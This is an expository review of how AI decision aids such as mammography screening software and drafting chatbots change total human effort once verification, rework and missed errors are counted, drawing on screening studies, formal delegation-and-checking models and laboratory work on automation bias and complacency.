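# How AI decision aids change total human effort and performance, counting the work of checking their outputs

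## What has to be counted: effort, errors and checking

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a prediction, alert, recommendation or draft, while the person remains responsible for the result. Examples include software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, a warning that appears when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact, and a chatbot that drafts a letter for someone else to sign. These aids take over some human work but also create some, because people have to read the output, check it, correct the errors they find, and deal with the ones they miss. Psychologists and engineers studied this trade-off in cockpits and process plants decades ago, before current AI existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

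### Where the human time goes

Breast screening is a convenient first case because screening programmes record so much of what they do. A radiologist looks at a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast, here of a woman without symptoms), forms a view, and then opens a copy on which software has placed marks. *Interpretation time of computer-aided detection at screening mammography*, which timed an older generation of such software, found that the second look took 23 seconds on average, adding 19% to the time of the unaided reading. Each marked cluster of calcifications (specks of calcium that can accompany a tumour) added 3.2 seconds, and each marked mass added 7.3. The marks led to additional findings in five cases, raised the radiologist's confidence in 38 and lowered it in 21. Because the software removed no part of the original reading, it could only add time, and any benefit had to come from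 better decisions.

Those 23 seconds cover reading the output and a first check of it. They leave out the work of installing the software, validating it on local images, running a pilot and continuing to test quality afterwards. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) point out in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* that this work often falls to radiologists, physicists and IT staff who are already scarce. Waiting for the output can also add time. It added none in the British trial deployment that Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, because the AI result was typically ready within 18 minutes and the first human reader typically reached the images two days later. But for a person typing questions into a chatbot over a poor connection, waiting can be most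 of the burden. Kenyan and Nigerian users told Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, about waiting for pages to load, retrying stalled queries and learning special ways of phrasing a request.

Verification and rework follow the AI's output. Verification is the work of finding out whether the output is right before relying on it, and rework is correcting or redoing an output that failed the check. Some of the work then moves to other people. In Norway, two radiologists read every screening examination independently, and if either sees something suspicious, the case goes to a consensus meeting. If the meeting does not resolve the suspicion, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, which take about an hour of a radiologist's time. A human or AI reader that flags more examinations therefore creates more work at these later stages. The last item to count is the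 work that missed errors cause. A missed cancer turns up months or years later in another department, where nobody attributes the hours spent on it to the screening software.

Total human effort is the sum of all this for a finished result, together with whatever remains of the original task:

*total human effort = remaining task + share of set-up + waiting + reading the output + verification + rework + work passed on + later work from missed errors*

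The net effort change is total human effort with the aid minus total human effort without it, for the same work at a stated quality. A negative number means the aid saves effort. Effort without the aid needs to be counted just as fully, since people working without it also double-check, consult colleagues and miss things.

Leaving out the passed-on work can change the answer a good deal. Kelly and colleagues used records from five British screening services to simulate replacing one of two human readers with AI. Human readings before arbitration (the panel review of disputed cases) fell by 46%, but arbitration readings rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Their totals imply that one arbitration reading takes as much time as five ordinary ones, which reduces the saving in reader time to 32%.

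The margin for extra recalls is smaller in Norway. Hovda and colleagues estimated that radiologists in the national programme spent 6.5 person-years on reading in 2024, 2.9 on consensus and 6.2 on assessing recalled women. Replacing one reader with AI would save about 3.3 person-years. But if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, recall work would grow to 10.8 person-years, more than cancelling the saving. On their assumptions, each additional percentage point of recalls adds about two person-years of work, so the break-even recall rate is roughly 4.9%. They also assumed one minute per reading, but the mean in the programme's database was 41 seconds after they excluded implausibly long readings. At 41 seconds, the saving is about 2.2 person-years and the break-even rate about 4.3%. Prospective studies have so far suggested no rise in recalls or a modest one, so the 5.5% rate is best treated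 as a pessimistic scenario.

### Time, workload and errors

Hours alone are not enough to judge whether an aid helped, because workload, the demand a task places on a person's limited capacity, can rise while time falls. This happens most obviously when the aid takes the easy cases and leaves people with a day of hard ones. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, found that radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations the software had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. The tagged examinations made up 57% of the total, so removing them would cut reading time by only about 43% and raise the average time per case.

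Radiologists may have read those normal-tagged images quickly because the images were easier, or because the tag led them to look less hard. Reading times alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but error rates can help. Error rates also need to be considered alongside time, because an aid may lower them simply by making everybody spend longer. And anyone can make an aid look efficient by skipping the checks, which reduces the measured hours but lets more errors through. This is why the definition includes the phrase "at a stated quality", and why studies need to report time, workload and error rate for the same people doing the same work.

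### Why most checking goes to false alarms

An aid's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. To judge how far to believe a flag, the user needs a third measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. It depends heavily on how common the condition is.

Take 10,000 cases of which 1% are true, and an aid with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

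| | True cases | Non-cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,080 flags, 90 are true, a positive predictive value of 8.3%. If each flag takes five minutes to check, the checking takes 90 hours, and 82.5 of them go to false alarms. With *p* for the share of true cases, the general formula is

*positive predictive value = p × sensitivity ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]*

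and trying other values in it shows where the checking burden comes from. Raising sensitivity to 99% hardly moves the positive predictive value, to 9.1%. Raising specificity to 99% instead lifts it to 48% and cuts the flags from 1,080 to 189. If one case in ten were true, the original aid would be right in half of its flags.

Real screening figures look similar. In the British records, which Kelly and colleagues followed for 39 months, 1.7% of the women had a cancer. The AI system had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, so about one in seven of its flags was a true case. The first human reader, with a sensitivity of 43.7% and a specificity of 95.2%, was also right in about one flag in seven. The false alarms therefore come more from the rarity of the disease than from the software, and only the difference between the AI's false alarms and the reader's belongs in the net change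 in effort. The AI's 54.1% sensitivity is measured against all cancers that surfaced within 39 months. Measured against only the cancers found in the screening round, it was 91.3%.

In the bottom row of the example, ten of the 8,920 cases that the aid did not flag, or one in 892, are true cases. A person who wants to catch them has to check all 8,920.

### How people misjudge an aid

*Automation bias* means giving an aid's output more weight than it deserves, so that the person adopts its errors. The term comes from aviation research, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, and was later applied to decision support for doctors.

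Over-reliance on a decision aid produces two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, the person follows a wrong recommendation. For example, a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the aid marked tissue that the radiologist would otherwise have passed over. In an *omission error*, the person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. Both occurred in the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, where faulty decision support raised prescribing errors by 86.6% and correct support cut them by 58.8%.

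*Complacency* is monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it arises when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and does not go away with simple practice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are more likely to miss an error when the system has generally been reliable or when they are at the end of a shift. The 2010 review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems that both stem from attention, and it may be impossible to tell which one caused a particular omission error.

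*Automation neglect*, the opposite fault, is giving an aid's output less weight than it deserves. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, define both biases relative to an ideal reasoner who weights the aid's information and their own correctly. By this definition, a person who often disagrees with the aid can still be over-relying on it, if they give it more weight than it deserves.

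*Effort crowd-out* occurs when people put less effort into their own judgement because an aid has already supplied one. It can coexist with neglect, which is giving the aid's output too little weight. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people responded too little to the AI's predictions and also tried less hard when those predictions were confident.

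*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to alerts after many have turned out to be false or trivial. With eleven false flags for every true one, as in the example above, quickly dismissing a flag is right nearly every time, but the habit makes people more likely to dismiss the true one too.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of why leaving a person in charge of checking may not work. Writing about operators of industrial plants, Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave people the rest, which amounts to monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

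Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Adding more alarms does not solve the problem either, because a mass of flashing red lights confuses the person who has to act on them.

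Bainbridge called monitoring a computer that makes decisions by fully specified rules "an impossible task". The computer works faster and with more variables than a person can follow, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is applying the rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, that judgement is a poor standard for accepting or rejecting the computer's decisions.

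Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people build it by acting and seeing what follows, and retrieve it easily only if they use it often. Operators also have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the largest investment in training.

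The paper argues from examples and earlier studies and does not estimate how much effort automation saves or adds overall. It does report one directly relevant case, a study by Ephrath in which system performance was worse with computer aiding because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. The paper's source for this case was a symposium talk, so it is weak evidence on its own. The paper also cites simulator work in which manual control was better for a single control loop and the autopilot was better in a busy cockpit, which suggests that aids are worth using when people are overloaded. A later reassessment, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, reviewed case studies in three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

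How much of this applies to a radiologist or an office worker depends on how they use the aid. A person who forms a view of every case before looking at the output stays in practice and is not a passive monitor, but one who looks only at flagged cases is close to Bainbridge's operator for the other 8,920. The claim that checking is impossible is also too strong for many present-day outputs. For example, a reader can look up a quotation in a drafted report without being able to write the report.

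### The parts of verification

Checking consists of several tasks that take different amounts of effort. Ma (2026), in the position paper *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, breaks down the checking of scientific papers into tasks that also apply to the output of decision aids. A checker has to find the claims, locate the evidence for each, identify the argument's assumptions, including unstated ones, and test whether the evidence supports the claim. Ma also includes judging whether the method suits the question and keeping track of limitations and contradictions.

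When a decision aid marks a mammogram, the first two steps of checking take almost no effort, because the claim is "something suspicious here" and the evidence is the patch of image under the mark. Testing whether the evidence supports the claim takes much more, because the radiologist has to do their own expert reading of that patch. A drafted summary of a patient's history, by contrast, may contain thirty claims in smooth prose, with the evidence scattered over years of notes. Most of the effort goes into finding the right page, after which each comparison is easy.

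The effort of checking assumptions is the hardest to count, because a checker may not know the assumptions exist. Kelly and colleagues set their system's threshold for flagging on images from 2016 and ran it at two screening services in 2023. It flagged 11.3% of women at one and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The old threshold no longer fitted, and nobody could have learned that from a single mammogram. The team saw the problem in about two weeks of pooled results and reset the threshold. This kind of checking is part of the ongoing work of running the service, and a study that only times individual readings will leave it out.

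Ma also points out that an author works out the structure of an argument once, but each reader who wants to check it has to reconstruct that structure. Ma therefore proposes that authors publish an explicit map of claims, evidence and assumptions alongside the paper, and accepts that drawing the map takes expert work. The map saves time overall when the time saved per checker, multiplied by the number of checkers, exceeds the time spent making it. A published paper may have hundreds of checkers, but the output of a decision aid often has only one, so a map prepared by a person would rarely save time overall. The balance improves if the aid itself can identify its evidence correctly. Ma gives no timings, and the size of these savings in practice remains an open empirical question.

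### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models identify the conditions under which checking is worth the effort, but they cannot show whether those conditions hold in a given workplace. Laboratory experiments can, because the experimenter decides when the aid is wrong and can compare people with and without it, but this means the experimenter also chooses the error rate. The review *Augmentation or erosion* discusses a mammogram-reading experiment in which a simulated system gave wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases, and warns against applying the resulting figures directly to practice.

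Experiments with clinicians test real experts on realistic cases, but the correct answers are often uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues had no definitive test for most of the chest conditions they studied, so they measured accuracy as agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced radiologists. Screening trials and hospital records cover many real patients, and long follow-up can reveal missed cases. But records contain only what somebody had a reason to write down, and outcomes may be known only for the patients whom a doctor chose to test, which economists call the selective labels problem. Timings can also be incomplete. The German screening study could measure reading time only in the group that used AI, so it cannot show how long the same radiologists would have taken without it.

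Workload questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which rates a task on six scales, measure strain that timing a task would miss, but they do not measure whether the work was right. Records from software and office work count large numbers of finished items but usually don't show when a colleague had to repair one. Surveys reach people whom no trial covers. Oyemike and colleagues surveyed 411 AI users and found that 91.5% of those who had received unreliable or locally irrelevant answers verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others. These figures show how common checking was among respondents, but the survey did not try to measure how long it took.

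## Formal models of when checking an AI output is worth the effort

A formal model of checking compares the time checking takes with the harm it prevents by catching errors, using the same units for both. The inputs are often guesses, but building the model shows which of them the answer depends on.

### Delegation and checking as one choice

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses how often to hand a task to an AI (*d*) and how much effort to put into checking its output (*s*), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The detection function φ(s) is the probability that the worker notices an error in a wrong output. With no effort the worker notices nothing, so φ(0) = 0, and each further bit of effort finds fewer new errors than the one before. A worker who notices an error discards the output and does the task by hand.

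Write p_w for the probability that the worker gets the task right by hand, and p_a for the probability that the AI gets it right. A correct result can come from the worker's own attempt, from a correct AI output, or from an AI error that the worker catches and then redoes correctly. Adding the three probabilities gives

*p = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w*

The costs follow the same branches. With C_w for the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a for the cost of getting an output from the AI, and C_v(s) for the cost of checking it,

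*cost = (1 − d)C_w + d[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w]*

The last term is rework, which grows with φ(s) because the worker has to redo a task each time they catch an error. Careless checkers look quick partly because they catch fewer errors and so have less to redo.

The worker chooses *d* and *s* to maximize a payoff, which is the benefit of a correct result, minus the loss from a wrong one, minus the effort of the work. The employer's payoff has the same form but different values. A wrong result usually hurts the employer more, and the employer's payoff may count only part of the worker's effort. For each of them, the harm from an error is the difference in value between a right result and a wrong one, which is convenient to measure in minutes of work.

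### A ten-minute task

In an invented example, a person does a task by hand in 10 minutes with 95% accuracy. An AI aid gets it right 80% of the time. Each request takes 1 minute to set up, and the output takes 4 minutes to check. The check catches 75% of the aid's errors, and the person then redoes those tasks.

A person who always uses the aid and always checks spends 1 + 4 + 0.20 × 0.75 × 10 = 6.5 minutes on average. Their accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.95 = 94.25%. The aid therefore saves 3.5 minutes per task and adds 0.75 errors per hundred tasks. It saves about 467 minutes, or nearly eight hours, for each extra error (3.5 ÷ 0.0075), so it is worth using only if avoiding an error is worth less time than that.

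The person could also skip the check and finish in one minute with 80% accuracy. Checking adds 5.5 minutes per task and prevents 14.25 errors per hundred tasks, so it is worth doing if avoiding an error is worth more than about 39 minutes of work. Below 39 minutes, the best policy is to use the aid without checking; between 39 and 467 minutes, to use the aid and check; and above 467 minutes, to work by hand.

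Checkers also wrongly reject some correct outputs, which Huang and colleagues leave out of their model. Suppose they reject 10% of the correct outputs. They then redo another eight tasks in every hundred unnecessarily, which raises the average time to 7.3 minutes. Accuracy falls to 93.85% because they get some of those eight wrong. The break-even loss from an error drops by half, to about 235 minutes.

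The formula also assumes that people are as accurate on the tasks they redo as on any other, but an aid may well fail on tasks that people also find hard. If the person is 80% accurate on the tasks the aid gets wrong and 98.75% accurate on the rest (which still averages 95%), accuracy with the aid and checking is only 92%, and the break-even point falls to 117 minutes.

| Way of working | Minutes per task | Accuracy | Beats working by hand if an error costs less than |
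|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 | 95% | – |
| Aid, no checking | 1 | 80% | 60 minutes |
| Aid with checking | 6.5 | 94.25% | 467 minutes |
| Aid with checking, 10% of correct outputs rejected | 7.3 | 93.85% | 235 minutes |
| Aid with checking, aid's errors fall on hard tasks | 6.5 | 92% | 117 minutes |

The time saved is nearly the same in the last three rows, but the break-even point varies fourfold. When the aided and unaided accuracies are this close, a small error in measuring either one can reverse the conclusion.

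Checking becomes less worthwhile as an aid improves. If the aid were right 98% of the time, the same four-minute check would be worthwhile only when an error wasted more than about 291 minutes, up from 39, because most checks would find nothing. It is therefore reasonable to monitor an aid somewhat less as it improves, and checking a reliable aid less is not by itself evidence of complacency.

### Why behaviour jumps, and how the employer can lose

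For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with *d*. If handing over one task is worth it, so is handing over all of them, so the best *d* is either 0 or 1. If an error loses the worker in the example 400 minutes, the best choice switches from never using the aid to always using it once the worker catches more than 74.3% of its errors.

Huang and colleagues show that this produces three kinds of behaviour. Workers who are fast at doing the task themselves but poor at checking avoid the AI. Workers who are slow at the task and poor at checking delegate everything and don't check, since each check takes effort and finds few errors. Workers who are good at checking delegate and check the output. Two workers with almost the same skills can fall into different groups and so work in completely different ways.

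Near a boundary, the switch makes little difference to the worker but can matter to the employer. If the employer loses 600 minutes to each error, a worker who catches 75% of errors gains half a minute per task by using the aid, after allowing for the errors, while the employer loses a minute. The employer benefits from the aid only when the worker catches more than about 76% of errors. Training that raises a worker's detection rate from 74% to 75% therefore leaves the employer worse off, because the worker starts using the aid, until further training raises the rate above about 76%.

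The losses are larger when the worker doesn't check at all. In the paper's illustrative settings, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65%. A correct result is worth 14 units more than a wrong one to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the worker's effort counts 30% as much for the employer as for the worker. For a worker of middling speed who is very poor at spotting errors, these settings imply that the worker gains 1.1 units per task from unchecked delegation and the employer loses 1.85. This happens even though the worker is acting in their own interest and isn't mistaken about the AI, because the saved effort mostly benefits the worker while the added errors mostly harm the employer.

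A better AI can lower the accuracy of some workers' output. In the same settings, when the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, some fast workers who used to do the job by hand find it worthwhile to give the job to the AI and leave its output unchecked. Their accuracy then falls from 75% to 70%. Paying workers directly for checking narrows the range of workers who make this switch, but it requires the employer to observe the checking as well as the result.

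Huang and colleagues test how far these conclusions depend on the assumptions by relaxing them one at a time. The jump depends on the straight-line assumption. If delegation becomes steadily more awkward as people do more of it, some workers delegate only part of their work and the jump becomes a slope. The conflict between worker and employer remains under this change and the others they try, including tasks of varying difficulty and errors that take less than a full redo to fix. The conflict gets worse when workers overestimate the AI, because they delegate too much, and when they have too little time to do the task by hand, because they have to delegate even if they are poor at checking. These results come from algebra and computation, so they show that the reasoning holds under different assumptions, but not how many real workers are in the harmful range.

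Huang and colleagues apply their model to one clinician's records from the radiology experiment of Agarwal and colleagues. A case counted as right only if all 14 diagnoses matched the experts' labels. Over 38 cases, the clinician scored 44.7% alone, the AI scored 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI scored 39.5%, which implies that the clinician caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors. Huang and colleagues rightly describe this as a way of mapping data to the model, not as a validation. The clinician took longer with the AI than without it, but they calculate a time saving of about a third by subtracting an estimate of the time spent on the interface. They also exclude the 4.9% of cases in which the clinician seemed to override a correct AI output, because the model doesn't allow for such overrides, although the accuracy differences being compared are only three to eight percentage points. The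 calculation also infers the clinician's payoff by assuming that the clinician checked optimally, so it cannot test whether clinicians do.

### Combining the aid's evidence with one's own

The function φ(s) gives the rate at which checking succeeds but does not describe how a person reaches a verdict. Signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s for analysing decisions based on noisy evidence, can model that process. Sorkin and Woods applied it in 1985 to people who monitor automated systems. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, develop it for aids that give a yes-or-no output, treating the aid and the person as two detectors, each with its own information about the same event.

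The correct way to combine the two is easiest to state in odds. A likelihood ratio is the number of times more likely a piece of evidence is in a true case than in a non-case. Then

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the aid's output × likelihood ratio of one's own evidence*

In the earlier example, the aid has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the condition is present in 1% of cases, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. The aid flags 90% of true cases and 10% of non-cases, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. It raises the odds to 1 to 11, which matches the 8.3% positive predictive value calculated before. If the person then looks at the case and sees something 11 times as likely in a true case as in a non-case, the odds become even. When the aid does not flag a case, the likelihood ratio is one-ninth and the odds fall to 1 to 891, so the person would need evidence 81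 times as strong to reach even odds.

In practice, people apply the rule as a threshold, which is how suspicious they must be before they act. A flag should lower the threshold, and the absence of a flag should raise it. The right ratio between the two thresholds, here 81, depends only on how informative the aid is, not on the person's skill or how serious errors are. The seriousness of errors does affect how high both thresholds should be.

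Meyer distinguished between two habits in using an alarm aid, compliance and reliance, as Douer and Meyer (2019) explain in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. *Compliance* is acting on an alarm. *Reliance* is taking the absence of an alarm to mean that all is well and turning to other work. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors. The same aid can deserve very different amounts of each. If its sensitivity rises from 90% to 99%, the likelihood ratio of an alarm barely changes, from 9 to 9.9, but that of no alarm falls from one-ninth to one-ninetieth. People should then comply about as much as before but rely on the aid far more.

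The value of checking differs between flagged and unflagged cases in the same way. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always gives the right answer. With the original aid, one in 12 flagged cases is true, so checking them is worthwhile if finding a true case is worth more than an hour of work. Only one in 892 unflagged cases is true, so checking those is worthwhile if finding a true case is worth more than about 74 hours. That much work may well be justified to find a cancer, but not to find a misfiled invoice.

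How much can a person and an aid gain by working together? Researchers in this field measure a detector's skill by d′ (read "d-prime"), the distance between the average evidence from true cases and from non-cases, in standard deviations. A detector with a d′ of 0 is guessing. With a threshold midway between the two averages, a d′ of 1 means being right 69% of the time, and a d′ of 2.3 means 87%. Writing d′_H for the person and d′_A for the aid, Meyer and Kuchar found that the best achievable combination is close to

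*combined d′ = √(d′_H² + d′_A² − 0.3·d′_H·d′_A)*

A person and an aid that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together, which corresponds to being right 74% of the time. They could reach 1.41 if the aid reported the strength of its evidence and not just a yes or no. When the two differ in skill, the gain nearly disappears. A person with a d′ of 1 can reach 1.08 with an aid whose d′ is 0.5, and 2.06 with an aid whose d′ is 2. In both cases the person spends time considering a second opinion for almost no improvement, and if they weight it badly, the pair does worse than its better member would alone.

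People weight an aid's advice badly, at least in the laboratory. Douer and Meyer asked 60 students to sort rectangles into long and short ones, which stood for defective and intact factory items, with a red or green light as the aid. Because the researchers controlled how much the two groups overlapped, they could calculate the best possible score. The combined d′ of student and aid fell 10% to 15% short of it in every pairing of weaker and stronger students with weaker and stronger aids. Students with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 2.3 reached only 2.0, so they would have done better to copy the light every time. They shifted their threshold about half as far as they should have.

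Some of the shortfall arose even when students used the aid correctly. Those with the easier rectangles and the weaker aid shifted their threshold by the right amount but still reached only 2.1 when 2.3 was possible, presumably because they misjudged some rectangles. Older experiments reviewed by Meyer and Kuchar fit the general pattern that people give too little weight to informative aids and some weight to useless ones. These experiments test how people weigh evidence they already have, not whether they choose to spend effort getting more. Meyer and Kuchar add that even a weak aid may be worth having if it makes monitoring less tiring.

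### When the aid and the person share their evidence

Multiplying the two likelihood ratios is correct only if the aid's output and the person's evidence are *conditionally independent*. This means that among true cases, and separately among non-cases, knowing whether the aid raised a flag does not help predict what the person saw. A radiologist and software reading the same mammogram are unlikely to meet this condition.

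Suppose the radiologist sees a bright patch that is 11 times as likely in a woman with cancer as in a woman without it, and the software has flagged the image. Multiplying by 9 for the flag and 11 for the patch gives even odds, a probability of 50%. But if the software flags every image with such a patch, this counts the patch twice. Once the radiologist has seen the patch, the flag adds no information, so its likelihood ratio given the patch is 1 and the correct odds are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%.

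The general rule is to replace the aid's overall likelihood ratio with its likelihood ratio given what the person already knows. This second ratio is much harder to estimate because it requires records of what people saw as well as what the aid did. How well radiologists allow for overlap between the aid's information and their own is a question for the experiments with clinicians. Meyer and Kuchar assumed the two were independent when they calculated the largest possible benefits, so they accept that real benefits are probably smaller.

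Repeated checks also help less when they rely on the same evidence. If two independent 90%-accurate aids both flag a case, its probability of being true rises from 1% to 45%. If the second aid is a copy of the first, the probability rises only to 8.3%, the same as with one aid. Two independent checks that each catch 75% of errors together catch about 94%, and Huang and colleagues assume this independence when they model several rounds of checking. If the second check misses exactly the same errors as the first, the pair still catches only 75% and takes twice as long. A second check is worth most when it draws on different evidence, such as a biopsy after a scan or the original document after a summary.

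### Whether human effort grows with the size of the job

These models deal with one task or one case at a time. Many people now give AI systems jobs that involve hundreds of decisions, and it would be useful to know whether the human effort grows in proportion. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that it does. Liang treats a job as a string of *E* separate decisions. A share ν (the Greek letter nu) of them are novel, in the sense that the AI cannot predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. The person also checks the output, corrects errors and splits the job into manageable pieces, and Liang assumes that each of these activities takes a constant amount of effort per decision, written c_v, c_c and c_d. Total human effort is then

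*H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E*

On this account, a job twice as large takes twice the human effort. A better AI reduces the sum in the brackets, but effort stays proportional to the size of the job. Effort stops growing with the job only if all four terms are zero, and Liang concludes that there is no intermediate case in which effort grows more slowly than the job.

Liang calls the equation "essentially bookkeeping", since the straight line follows directly from assuming constant effort per decision. The paper's simulations add up the same constant amounts of effort, so they had to produce a straight line too, but they are more useful for seeing where the effort goes. They assume that specifying a novel decision takes one unit of effort and correcting an error takes two. When 30% of the decisions were novel, a basic AI left the person with 0.84 units of work per decision, more than half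 of it correcting errors. A more accurate AI that fixed most of its own mistakes cut this to 0.36 units, of which 0.30 was specification, which no gain in accuracy can remove. When 80% of the decisions were novel, the basic AI left 1.99 units per decision, about twice the effort Liang assumes the job takes without AI.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the job, and Liang lists several ways it could fail. One instruction may settle many later decisions. Automatic tests or formal proofs may replace human checking, although someone still has to specify what the program should do. An AI that learned a person's wishes during a job would need fewer and fewer instructions, so effort could grow far more slowly than the job. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no current system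 showed it. Statistical sampling could also reduce checking, since a random sample of about 400 outputs is enough to estimate an error rate to within five percentage points, whether the batch holds ten thousand or a million. Sampling won't find the individual errors, but for some purposes the error rate is enough.

For most practical purposes, how often a person has to check the work matters more than whether total checking effort grows linearly with the length of the job. Liang considers a job in which every step has to succeed. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a 100-step job succeeds less than 1% of the time, and a person who wants each stretch between checks to be at least 80% reliable has to check the work every 4 steps. By the same formula, they have to check every 22 steps at 99% reliability and every 223 steps at 99.9%. Checking effort is proportional to the length of the job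 in all three cases, but it falls by a factor of more than fifty as reliability per step rises from 95% to 99.9%.

Savings in calendar time can differ from savings in effort. Liang extends the model to teams, where each extra person adds coordination work and more productive people create more output for the others to fit together. In an example with invented numbers for a job of 5,000 decisions, the ideal team shrinks from 100 people to about 18 as AI improves. The time to finish falls by 45%, while total effort, measured as people multiplied by time, falls by about 90%.

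To support the model, Liang cites studies of software development, including a trial in which experienced programmers were slower with AI. Liang infers that their tasks were novel from the slowdown itself, so the model would fit any result. A proper test would measure novelty beforehand, hold it constant and vary the size of the job.

### Verification as the scarce input

If producing an output becomes quick but checking it does not, checking limits how much useful work gets done. In the example of the ten-minute task, a person finishes 48 tasks in an eight-hour day by hand and about 74 with the aid. If the set-up took no time, the number would rise only to 87, because each task would still need four minutes of checking and an average of 1.5 minutes of rework. Halving the checking time instead would raise the number from 74 to 107, provided the person missed no more errors than before.

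Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make this argument about the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks.) They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automating falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying depends on human time and experience, so it falls slowly if at all. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. In their view, people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code because a person can judge these outputs in seconds.

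The danger comes from work that is easy to automate but takes too much effort to verify. Firms can still profit from it by skipping the checks, as long as somebody else bears part of the harm. In the example, a person who stops checking produces 480 results a day instead of 74, but 96 of the 480 are wrong. Huang and colleagues found the same conflict between worker and employer, except that here the firm saves the effort and the errors harm its customers or the public.

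Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, and firms that automate junior jobs stop training the next generation of experts. Bainbridge had a similar fear about plants that depended on former manual operators. Using AI to check AI gives false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots, so the independence condition applies here too, though independence is a matter of degree. A second system that shares most of the first one's errors still catches the rest, but it is a mistake to assume it catches more.

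The prediction depends on the cost of verification falling more slowly than the cost of production. *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray's plain-language account of the paper, supports the fall in production costs with scores on a coding benchmark and the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. For verification, it points to the limits of human time and experience. But even if human hours are limited, automatic tests, links to sources and clearer displays can shorten each check, and Catalini and colleagues themselves urge firms and governments to invest in such tools. Murray also reports a fall of about 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. This is consistent with firms cutting junior posts, but it does not measure anyone's ability to check. A direct test of the prediction would track how many minutes people spend per correctly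 verified result, on the same kind of work, as the aids improve.

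## Laboratory experiments on over-reliance and checking

Laboratory experiments can measure the share of an aid's errors that people catch, which is an assumption in formal models. The experiments that started this research used simplified flight tasks on a desktop computer, in which a person steered while an aid monitored the instruments.

### Monitoring an aid while doing other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed a simulated aircraft's fuel by hand, while software looked for malfunctions on the gauges. The share of malfunctions the software caught stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were noticing substantially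 fewer of the malfunctions the software missed than people in the alternating group.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the details of what appears to be the first of these experiments. Twenty-four adults each supervised four meters, and a pointer drifted off centre 16 times every ten minutes. Normally the software lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The constant software handled either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, and the changing software switched between those two rates.

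The groups did about equally well in the first block. After the fourth block, people with the changing software were catching over 80% of its failures, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

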